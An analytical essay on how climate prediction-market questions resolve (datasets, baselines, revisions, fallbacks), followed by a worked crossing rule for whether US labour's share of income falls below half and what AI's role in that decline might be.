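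Other questions combine datasets. Manifold's *Will 2025 be the warmest year on record?* required at least two of NASA, NOAA and Berkeley Earth to show a record. Solflare's *Will the world pass 2 degrees Celsius over pre-industrial levels before 2050?* reproduces a Kalshi question that requires two of four agencies to report a calendar year at 2°C or more.

A few questions are about long-term warming. Manifold's *Will the climate heat up more than 2°C before 2050?* is about the 20-year average, and its *Climate change* question was about the month in which a 30-year trend published by Copernicus would first reach 1.41°C.

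| Question and source | Rounding and ties | Later revisions | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi: 2026 hottest year (NASA) | A tie is a no | Ignored after expiry | Data release or 1 April 2027 | Pending |
| Polymarket: 2025 hottest year (NASA) | A tie is a no | Ignored | Data release | No |
| Manifold: 2024 at 1.5°C (Berkeley Earth) | 1.50 counts | No rule | January 2025 report | Yes |
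| Manifold: 2025 warmest year (two of three) | Most precise published figures; a tie is a no | Latest figures at the deadline count | End of January 2026 | No |
| Solflare's copy of Kalshi: a year at 2°C (two of four) | 2.0 counts | No rule in the summary | Before 2050 | Open |
| Manifold: 20-year average above 2°C ("a reputable source") | 2.01 counts, 2.0 does not | No rule | Before 2050 | Open |
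| Manifold: trend at 1.41°C (Copernicus) | 1.41 counts | No rule | Monthly | October 2025 |

Manifold's *Will the global near-surface temperature exceed 1.5℃ above the preindustrial average* comes closest to relying on an official declaration. It covers any year from 2023 to 2027 and uses WMO data. The WMO's figure of 1.55°C for 2024 makes the answer yes, although the WMO gave that figure for a single year and did not rule on whether the Paris limit had been crossed.

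### How 2024 could be both a yes and a no

RealClimate (2025) puts 2024 at 1.45 to 1.65°C above 1850–1900, depending on the dataset. A question about whether the year reached 1.5°C would therefore resolve yes under Berkeley Earth's *Global Temperature Report for 2024*, which gives 1.62°C, and no under the lowest dataset in the RealClimate comparison. With a threshold of 1.6°C, it would still resolve yes under Berkeley Earth's figure but no under WMO's.

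The choice of baseline can affect how a question resolves more than the choice of dataset. Polymarket's *Global heat increase greater than 1.30°C for 2024?* resolved as no, although 2024 was more than 1.30°C above the pre-industrial level in every dataset RealClimate compared. The question used NASA's 1951–1980 baseline, which isn't in the title, so people who read only the title could have bet on yes and lost.

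Manifold's question *Will global temperatures exceed 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels by 2030?* included background on warming but no resolution rule, and a commenter asked for a data source and an averaging period. Traders put the probability at 90%, although the background cited the IPCC's expectation that the 20-year average would pass 1.5°C in the early 2030s, after the deadline. The traders were probably forecasting a single year above 1.5°C.

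### What the January 2027 figures will settle

The same split could happen in 2026. In early November, Hausfather expected a record in the Berkeley Earth and NASA datasets, but thought it too close to call in three others, including NOAA's, and unlikely in Copernicus's. If those expectations held, Kalshi's NASA question and a repeat of Manifold's two-of-three rule would resolve yes, while a question based on Copernicus would resolve no. November's heat has since raised the odds of a record.

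Manifold's *Will global warming be 1.5 °Celsius or higher in 2026* is easier to predict, because Berkeley Earth already considers that virtually certain. Manifold's *What will the average global surface air temperature be in 2026* will copy the result of a Metaculus question, which uses the first full-year figure from the website Climate Change Tracker. The Metaculus forecast made in mid-2026 was 1.45°C, but Hausfather projected about 1.52°C even before November's record.

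Good Judgment Open's *Will the monthly global land and sea temperature anomaly reach or exceed* (2026) resolves yes if NOAA reports an anomaly of 1.40°C or more for any month of 2026. NOAA's first reported figure counts, even if it later changes. When the question opened, NOAA's highest monthly figure was 1.44°C, for September 2023. AFP's *World crosses 2C warming threshold in November* (2026) reports that November was 0.27°C above the highest month before 2026 in the Copernicus record, so a yes is very likely.

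### Rounding, revisions and disputes

NASA publishes monthly temperatures to two decimal places. Manifold's *Global Average Temperature April 2026 per LOTI v4 vs 1951-1980 base period* sets the boundaries between answers at half-hundredths, such as 1.145 and 1.195°C, so a published figure of 1.20°C can belong to only one answer. NASA's first update decides the question, but the question's creator can wait at least 24 hours if the number looks wrong.

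In early May, one trader who was following the data station by station expected a result of about 1.18°C. The trader calculated that without data from an Antarctic station called Elizabeth, the result would be 1.198°C, in the next bracket up. After Elizabeth's data arrived, traders put 96% on the lower bracket. Using the first release resolves the question quickly, but near a boundary traders end up forecasting which stations will report before NASA runs its analysis.

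Ignoring revisions also leaves open which version of the old record a new year has to beat. Suppose NASA lowers its figure for 2024 to 1.27°C and then reports 1.28°C for 2026. That would make 2026 the hottest year in NASA's table, but Kalshi's answer would be no because 2026 would only match the fixed threshold of 1.28°C. Polymarket's rules for 2025 used the figures for earlier years as they stood at the release, so the same numbers would have given a yes. Either rule works if traders know it in advance.

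Data providers sometimes revise past temperature figures. A commenter on Manifold's *Will global warming be 1.5 °Celsius or higher in 2025* noticed that Berkeley Earth seemed to have lowered its figure for 2023 from the 1.54°C quoted in the question. This didn't affect the result, because Berkeley Earth's *Global Temperature Report for 2025* puts 2025 at 1.44°C, below the threshold. On Manifold's *Will global warming be 1.5 °Celsius or higher in 2024*, one trader couldn't understand why the probability was about 99% when a site showed 1.3°C, then realised that the site was out of date.

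Real-money questions about weather and earthquakes have caused more serious trouble. On Polymarket, someone proposes an outcome and others can dispute it. Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents* describes an earthquake question in which the proposer relied on the first official report. The US Geological Survey often revises such reports within hours, and a revision of any size can be grounds for a dispute. In May 2026, a technical failure caused questions about daily temperatures in Miami, Mexico City, Seoul and Hong Kong to resolve incorrectly, according to posts collected in Autodidacts' *All Polymarket temperature markets have disappeared*. One user complained that Miami's 86–87°F bracket had resolved as no although the official high was 87°F. Even a clearly worded question can resolve incorrectly if the software that settles it reads the wrong number or reads it too early.

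### Settling a 20-year average before the data exist

A trader on the Manifold question *Will the climate heat up more than 2.5°C before 2050?* pointed out that the 20-year average for 2050 arguably requires data up to 2060. A question writer can wait for the data, use the average of the latest 20 years, or accept an estimate.

The choice of measure could decide how a question about 2°C before 2050 resolves. If long-term warming starts at 1.37°C in 2025 and continues at 0.27°C per decade, it reaches 2°C in about 2048. A 20-year average centred on that year also reaches 2°C, but nobody could confirm it until about 2058. The average of the latest 20 years would reach 2°C only in about 2058, so a question that used it would resolve no. The first single year above 2°C should come earlier, and forecasters on a related Metaculus question expect it in mid-2042.

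The prices fit this order. Traders gave Kalshi's question about a single year an 80% chance and Manifold's question about the 20-year average a 50% chance. Differences between the traders or the dates may explain some of the gap, so the gap isn't a precise measure of the wording's effect.

Questions that rely on an estimate can resolve sooner, but the estimate has to match the quantity people care about. The creator of the 1.41°C question described the Copernicus trend as a rolling 30-year average. Such an average would be far lower than the published figure, which is the end of a line fitted to 30 years of data. The mistake caused no dispute because anyone could look up 1.41°C on the Copernicus monitor. Traders were confused only about where to look, because the chart on the main website was out of date and the creator had to direct them to another page.

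Manifold's *In which year will global warming reach 1.5 degrees Celsius?* relies on a less stable estimate, the "20-year smoothing" line in a Wikipedia chart. Near the end of the record, the line lacks the later years needed for smoothing, so its position depends on the chart-maker's method and can shift as new data arrive. An editor could also replace the chart. The question's creator promises to use "another neutral source" if the chart disappears, which leaves the creator to choose the method.

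It would be better to resolve questions with a published scientific method. *Earlier Warning on Global Warming* (Pichler and Kirchengast, 2026) describes one that calculates the 20-year average up to the current year and ten years ahead, with uncertainties. A question writer could name such an estimate, say which edition counts, and require its central value to stay above the threshold in two successive yearly editions. Forecasters would then be predicting an estimate that later data could overturn, but the question would resolve within a year or two of the apparent crossing instead of ten.

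### Clean questions attract the money

Most trading is on questions about a single month or year. Polymarket's *Will global temperature increase by more than 1.19C in September 2025?* drew hundreds of traders, while Kalshi's *Climate change* list from January 2026 shows little trader interest in a distant threshold.

| Question | Money traded |
|---|---|
| Polymarket: 2025 hottest year | About $3 million |
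| Polymarket: September 2025 above 1.19°C | $773,000 |
| Kalshi: hottest January | $175,466 |
| Kalshi: 2026 hottest year | $12,886 |
| Kalshi: a year at 2°C before 2050 | $5,620 |

The Kalshi figure for 2026 is low partly because the year had barely begun. For the 2°C question, the long wait for a payout is a more lasting obstacle. Someone who buys a yes contract for 80 cents and collects a dollar in 2042 gains 25% over 16 years, or about 1.4% a year, unless the exchange pays interest on the stake. Such a small return gives few people a reason to correct a price that is slightly too low.

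Metaculus users don't tie up money, and they are willing to forecast the distant future. Metaculus' *When will the global annual mean surface air temperature moving average* lists 693 forecasters for the 2026 temperature and 595 for warming by 2100, but only 38 for its own question about a three-year average. That question's title refers to an average above 1.3°C, but its full wording requires at least 1.31°C, so an average of 1.305°C satisfies only the title.

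The best evidence of accuracy comes from very short forecasts. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow’s High Temperature* (Crosier, 2026) compared Kalshi's prices with official forecasts for seven American cities. Kalshi's traders beat the best single public forecast in six cities. Across all seven, their typical error was about 10% smaller after one hour of trading. Forecasts a month or two ahead can also be close. On the Metaculus question *What will be the highest surface air temperature anomaly*, forecasters expected 0.874°C for late 2025, and the result was 0.91°C.

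There is much less evidence for judging forecasts about a whole year. In January 2026, Kalshi's price implied a 26% chance that the year would be the hottest on record. Borenstein (2026) reports in *This summer isn't breaking heat records* that Hausfather put the chance at 7% in March and 35% by August. If NASA announces a record, Kalshi's January price will have been closer than Hausfather's March estimate, but one year can't show whose probabilities are more reliable. Forecasts that the 20-year average will exceed 2°C can't be checked for decades.

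The forecasts that can be checked soonest therefore don't cover the long-term level, which matters most. Brown (2025) acknowledges this difference in *How Quickly Will The Globe Warm?*, which introduces contracts on the first month and the first year above 1.75°C and 2°C at ForecastEx, another American exchange. The article doesn't name a dataset. If the contracts used the Copernicus record, the monthly 1.75°C question would have been settled before it opened, because December 2023 had already reached 1.78°C.

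A question author can pair yearly questions with one about the long-term estimate. The yearly questions would show early on whether forecasters are any good, but the long-term question would remain the one that matters. Forecasters who score well on the yearly questions may still do poorly on the long-term one, because next year's temperature depends heavily on El Niño, while warming by 2050 depends on emissions.

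### If the source disappears

Forster and colleagues warn in their 2026 update that funding decisions threaten climate monitoring. Several of the largest forecasting questions depend on one NASA table, so their fallback clauses will matter if that table becomes unavailable.

Kalshi gives itself the most discretion. Its *CFTC Regulation 40.2(a) Notification Regarding the Initial Listing* (2022), a filing with the US regulator, says that if the data source becomes unreliable, the exchange can name a new one that is "objective and verifiable". For local temperatures, Kalshi's *GLOBALTEMPERATURE* says that if no data exist by the deadline, the exchange settles at the last fair price, which it determines itself. Traders then get back roughly what their positions were worth, but the settlement doesn't show whether their forecasts were right.

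Under Polymarket's *Where will 2026 rank among the hottest years on record?*, the judge first looks for other NASA data. If NASA has published nothing for 2026 by 1 March 2027, a "consensus of credible reporting" decides. That works for a year that is clearly the hottest in every dataset, but Hausfather expects the groups to disagree about 2026, so there may be no consensus to report.

The two-of-three question on Manifold has better rules for missing data. If one source fails, both of the others have to show a record, and if two fail, the question resolves on the remaining one. It is annulled only if all three fail. But NASA relies on NOAA's data, so a cut at NOAA could remove two of the three sources. The four agencies Kalshi uses for its 2°C question also share data.

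A private source can also disappear or change its methods. According to *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co. on Markets* (Gil, 2026), Kalshi will use a private weather company's data to settle some of its weather questions. Trading in Kalshi's climate and weather category is on pace for $1.1 billion a year, so a settlement error could be expensive.

The best fallback for a discontinued source is a named dataset that shares little data with it, adjusted for the usual difference between the two. Suppose a question requires 1.50°C of warming by the IPCC method, but those figures are no longer published, and Copernicus reports 1.56°C. Copernicus was 0.08°C higher than the IPCC method in 2024 and 2025, so the adjusted figure is 1.48°C and the question resolves no. Without the adjustment, the change of source would make it resolve yes.

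### The clauses that AI questions need

Three invented questions about slow AI outcomes show which of these clauses are easy to forget:

| Clause | Will AI cause mass unemployment by 2035? | Will US clerical employment be 20% below its 2015–2019 average by 2035? | Will AI make most government decisions by 2040? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured quantity | Missing | Partly there, but no list of occupations | Missing |
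| Threshold | Missing | Present | "Most", with no way to count decisions |
| Source and edition | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Averaging period | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Rounding and revisions | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Fallback source | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Test of AI's role | Missing | Not needed | Missing |

The second question is the easiest to fix. Its author could require average employment in a fixed list of occupations over 2033–2035 to be at least 20.0% below the 2015–2019 average. Both averages would come from the same edition of one survey, published by a stated date in 2036. The resolution deadline would move to that date.

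Temperature questions can resolve on the first release because most revisions are small, but that clause needs changing for questions about jobs. American statisticians revise their monthly count of jobs every year to match tax records, and a revision can be large compared with a month's change, so it is safer to wait for the first edition after that correction. Statisticians also redraw the boundaries between occupations from time to time, so the question writer has to specify how to convert the old categories into the new ones. For the April temperature question, its author promised only to consult traders if NASA changed its version or baseline, which is reasonable for a question lasting a few weeks but too vague for one lasting ten years.

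Missing data are also a risk. During the US government shutdown in autumn 2025, nobody carried out October's household survey, so that month has no official unemployment rate. A question writer could let the average omit up to three of its 36 months and name a second survey to use if more are missing. The second survey would need adjusting, as a replacement temperature dataset would, because household and employer surveys count jobs differently.

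The first question needs a threshold for "mass" and a named estimate of AI's effect, and the employment survey can't supply either. Better wording alone won't fix the third question, because no source yet tracks government decisions made by AI, and even a carefully written fallback clause has to name one.

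## A worked crossing rule for labour's share of income

The United States has an official annual series for labour's share of income, and the share may fall below half in 2026. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026) puts employees' pay and benefits at 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter. The series is long enough to try out the tools from climate science on real data. The rule below is a constructed example, not an existing standard.

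Gross domestic income (GDI) is the total that people, companies and governments receive from production, including pay, profits, rents and some taxes. It should equal gross domestic product (GDP), but the two are based on different data and don't quite match, according to *Gross Domestic Income* on FRED, a database run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The figures come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US national accounts.

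### The series and its revisions

Labour's share peaked at 58.4% in 1970 and was 56.5% in 2001, 51.7% in 2022 and 50.9% in 2025, according to FRED's *Shares of gross domestic income*. International Business Times reports that it could fall below half in 2026, which would be the first time since 1929, when it was 49.5% in FRED's data. The newspaper describes this as the first time since records began in 1929, which overlooks the 1929 figure.

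The 50% line matters only for this ratio. Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) names GDP instead of GDI in its headline, and also reports an analysis that put workers' share of national income at 54.7% in the second quarter. That share is higher because national income leaves out the wear and tear on buildings and machines, which makes it smaller than GDI. A third measure, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*, is also above half.

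BEA revises the series as tax records and other late data arrive. For 2025, the spring estimate follows from dividing pay, which FRED listed at $15,768 billion, by average GDI of $30,551 billion:

15,768 / 30,551 = 51.6%

| Year | Earlier estimate, % | Edition | September 2026 edition, % | Revision, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 53.2 | October 2023 | 53.0 | −0.2 |
| 2022 | 52.2 | October 2023 | 51.7 | −0.5 |
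| 2023 | 51.8 | December 2025 | 51.5 | −0.3 |
| 2024 | 51.9 | December 2025 | 51.4 | −0.5 |
| 2025 | 51.6 | Spring 2026 | 50.9 | −0.7 |

The October 2023 figures are from an older edition on FRED. The average size of the five revisions is:

(0.2 + 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.7) / 5 = 0.44 points

An upward revision of that size would lift the third quarter's 49.6% to 50.04% and undo the crossing. All five revisions were downward, so the next may well lower the figure further. But the last three entered the series within the same nine months, so they are weak evidence of a lasting pattern.

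Revisions to GDI can move the share even if the pay figure stays the same. FRED listed GDI for 2023 at $26,851 billion in May 2024 and at $27,486 billion by January 2026, an increase of 2.4%. With pay held at its later figure, that revision alone lowers the share by 1.2 percentage points.

### Whether 2026 will end below half

One quarter at 49.6% doesn't guarantee a year below 50%. *Labor share of income hits record low as corporate profits soar* (2026), from the socialist news site WSWS, quotes a calculation by Greg Ip of the Wall Street Journal that put the first quarter at 51%. Ip made that calculation before the September edition, which lowered the 2025 figure by 0.7 points.

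Suppose that edition also took 0.7 points off the first quarter, that the second quarter was halfway between the first and the third, and that the fourth repeats the third:

(50.3 + 49.95 + 49.6 + 49.6) / 4 ≈ 49.9%

If the first quarter stays at 51%, the same calculation gives 50.1%. So 2026 is close enough to the line that a revision of the usual size could put it on either side. The calculations below use 49.9%.

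### One-, five- and twenty-year averages

A five-year average ending in 2026 is still clearly above half:

(51.7 + 51.5 + 51.4 + 50.9 + 49.9) / 5 = 255.4 / 5 = 51.1%

That would be the lowest five-year average in the record, but a revision of the usual size could not bring it below 50%. The 20-year average is higher still. The shares for 2007–2026 add up to 1,055.8, taking the years before 2021 from the December 2025 edition:

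1,055.8 / 20 = 52.8%

The year in which the longer averages cross 50% depends on labour's share in future years. The table shows three invented futures and, for each, the last year of the first averaging period with an average below 50%.

| Average | Share stays at 49.6% from 2027 | Share falls 0.5 points a year from 2027 | Share returns to 50.9% from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2026 | 2026 | 2026, then back above |
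| 5 years | 2029 | 2029 | Never |
| 20 years | 2041 | 2036 | Never |

In the first future, the five-year average crosses narrowly:

(50.9 + 49.9 + 49.6 + 49.6 + 49.6) / 5 = 249.6 / 5 = 49.92%

In the second, it is lower:

(50.9 + 49.9 + 49.4 + 48.9 + 48.4) / 5 = 247.5 / 5 = 49.50%

Revisions to a five-year average tend to be smaller than revisions to its latest year, because the estimates for older years have mostly settled. The earlier estimates in the revision table average 52.1% for 2021–2025, and the September 2026 figures average 51.7%. An upward revision of the same 0.4 points would undo the crossing in the first future but not in the second.

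A five-year average is very unlikely to cross the threshold before 2028. For it to cross in 2027, labour's share would have to fall below 46.3% that year, a drop of more than 3.6 points from 49.9%. The largest one-year drop in the record is 2.3 points, in 1946.

### A trial on the 53% line

Employees' share has already fallen below 53%, so the crossing rule can be tested at that threshold on past data, as climate scientists do with hindcasts. The share was at least 53% in every year from 1949 to 2010.

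| Average | First below 53% | Back at or above 53% | Below 53% again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2011 | 2016 | 2022 |
| 5 years | 2013 | 2019 | 2023 |
| 20 years | 2025 | – | – |

The five-year average removed some noise but still crossed the threshold, then crossed back six years later. The 20-year average avoided that reversal because it did not cross until 2025, when it reached 52.97%, and a small upward revision could still undo that crossing. The trial uses revised figures throughout, so it tests the averaging but not how well the rule would have worked with the estimates available at the time.

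### The rule, clause by clause

The constructed question is "Will US employees' share of gross domestic income fall below half by the end of 2035?"

| Clause | Wording | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator and edition | Compensation of employees, paid, as a percentage of GDI (BEA code A4002E), with every year taken from the same September edition | The spring estimate for 2025 was 0.7 points higher than the September one |
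| Averaging window | The mean of the latest five calendar years, rounded to two decimals | Five years smooths out much of a recession and doesn't take decades |
| Threshold and margin | The threshold is 50%, and a mean below 49.50% is an immediate yes | The half-point margin is larger than the latest revision to a five-year mean |
| Provisional status | A mean from 49.50% to 49.99% is provisional, and becomes a yes if the same five years still average below 50% two September editions later | A small but real crossing can count once the revisions are in |
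| Return | If a later five-year mean exceeds 50.50%, the judge records a return and its date, but the yes stands | The crossing of 53% reversed, and "crossed, then returned" describes that better than a plain yes or no |
| Fallback | If a September edition is over 12 months late, the judge uses the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) share, adjusted for the average difference between the two over their last five shared years | The two measures have different levels |
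| Cause | A yes makes no claim about AI, and any statement about AI's part appears separately and names the estimate behind it | The series can't separate AI from other causes |

The best window depends on the trend and the noise. A straight line fitted to 2006–2025 falls by 0.12 points a year, and a typical year departs from it by 0.9 points. With those values, the formula used earlier for AI indicators gives a window of five years. If the share keeps falling by half a point a year, the formula would give two years, but a single recession could then determine whether the threshold counts as crossed.

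In the first invented future, the mean becomes provisional in September 2030 and the answer becomes yes in September 2032. In the second, the mean is exactly 49.50% in September 2030, which is also provisional, and the next year's 48.90% makes the answer yes in September 2031. The answer therefore comes five or six years after the first single year below half. Someone who needs an earlier signal can ask about 2026 alone. If the mean first became provisional in September 2035, the question would stay open until 2037.

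Quarterly figures don't count, partly because they arrive in stages. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) leaves gross domestic income (GDI) out of its first estimate for a quarter. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) was the first release with GDI for that quarter, and it raised the estimate of GDP growth from 3.4% to 4.3%. For the annual figures, a judge can use ALFRED, the St. Louis Fed's archive of old editions, to check what figures each edition contained.

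The 12-month grace period allows for publication delays. In 2025, for example, the government shutdown pushed the first figures for the third quarter back to 23 December, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Gross Domestic Product, 3rd Quarter 2025 (Initial Estimate) and Corporate Profits (Preliminary)* (2025).

The fallback to the BLS share is the weakest part of the rule. In the first quarter of 2026, that share was 53.7%, about 2.7 points above Ip's figure, so the adjustment would be large. The BLS also builds its measure largely from BEA data, so it could replace a discontinued table but could not continue if BEA stopped collecting the underlying figures. Our World in Data's *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)* offers an International Labour Organization series, but it adds an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their work, so it measures something different.

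### Why the share was falling before modern AI

Most of the decline came before ChatGPT's release in 2022. BEA's measure fell by 6.7 percentage points from its peak in 1970 to 2022. It would fall by another 1.8 points, about a fifth of the total decline, if it reached the 49.9% assumed for 2026. The BLS measure has a similar history. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, reports that it was 66.2% in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54 and 57% since 2010.

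Extending the past trend gives a rough estimate of what labour's share would be without AI. A line drawn from 2001 to 2022 and extended to 2026 gives 50.8%, while a line from 1970 gives 51.2%. The assumed figure for 2026 is 0.9 points below the first estimate and 1.3 points below the second. The share ordinarily departs from its trend by about this much, so the gap isn't good evidence of a new cause. It doesn't rule one out either, because AI might have lowered a share that would otherwise have recovered.

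Economists disagree about the long decline. International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026) lists weaker bargaining power, automation and changes in how businesses record income. The last is partly an accounting matter. If a surgeon who owns a clinic cuts her salary from $300,000 to $100,000 and takes the other $200,000 as profit, labour's share falls although she does the same work for the same total income. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve said in November that such changes explain part of the fall but a downward trend remains after adjusting for them, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026).

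Barr attributed the rest to technology that reduces demand for workers, industries with fewer and larger companies, and workers' weaker bargaining power. GDN Online adds globalisation and the decline of unions. These explanations overlap, because a company that can move a factory abroad or automate it has a stronger position in wage talks even if it does neither. It may therefore not be possible to divide the fall neatly between causes.

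Barr also said that the fall had been particularly steep over the past year, which is consistent with an effect from the spread of AI but doesn't establish one. In *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, Roytburg (2026) reports that Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the economy's productivity gains so far predate AI. The payroll study of young Americans found no widespread displacement across the economy either.

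Employees' total pay has kept growing too, rising by 4.8% before inflation between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to ALFRED's *National Income*. Labour's share fell because other income grew faster. BEA reports that profits from current production rose by $384 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and by another $206 billion in the third.

AI may have contributed to those profits without replacing anyone. Suppose an economy has an income of 100, of which employees receive 51. If makers of AI chips then earn an extra profit of 2 and nothing else changes, labour's share falls to 51/102, or 50%. An investment boom in AI could therefore push the share below half before AI has displaced many people. Displacement by AI has probably had little effect on the share so far. The effect of profits from AI could be larger and needs a separate estimate by industry.

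### What a yes would show

If the answer is yes, employees received less than half of the country's income, on average, over five years. That would be a substantial and probably persistent change in how income is divided, but it would not prove that workers had been displaced. International Business Times reported the 49.6% figure in the same week that it reported weekly unemployment claims at their lowest in decades. Claims mostly reflect layoffs and would not show a slowdown in hiring, so a question about displacement requires separate figures for employment or hours.

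Workers can be displaced even if labour's share has not crossed the threshold. If a bank replaces 1,000 clerks and pays the same total to 200 engineers, labour's share doesn't change. Large executive salaries also count as employee pay, so the share can stay the same while most workers receive less of it.

A finding that the threshold had been crossed would leave even more questions about disempowerment unanswered. People who lose wages could live on profits if they owned the companies, but few Americans own much. The wealthiest tenth of households hold nearly three-quarters of the country's wealth and the bottom half about 2%, according to the Federal Reserve survey that Barr cited. That makes a low labour share more worrying for most people's incomes, but a low share doesn't show whether they can still change the rules. If voters responded by electing a government that taxed profits and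 paid every household a dividend, they would have used their influence, but labour's share would stay below half because such payments are not wages.
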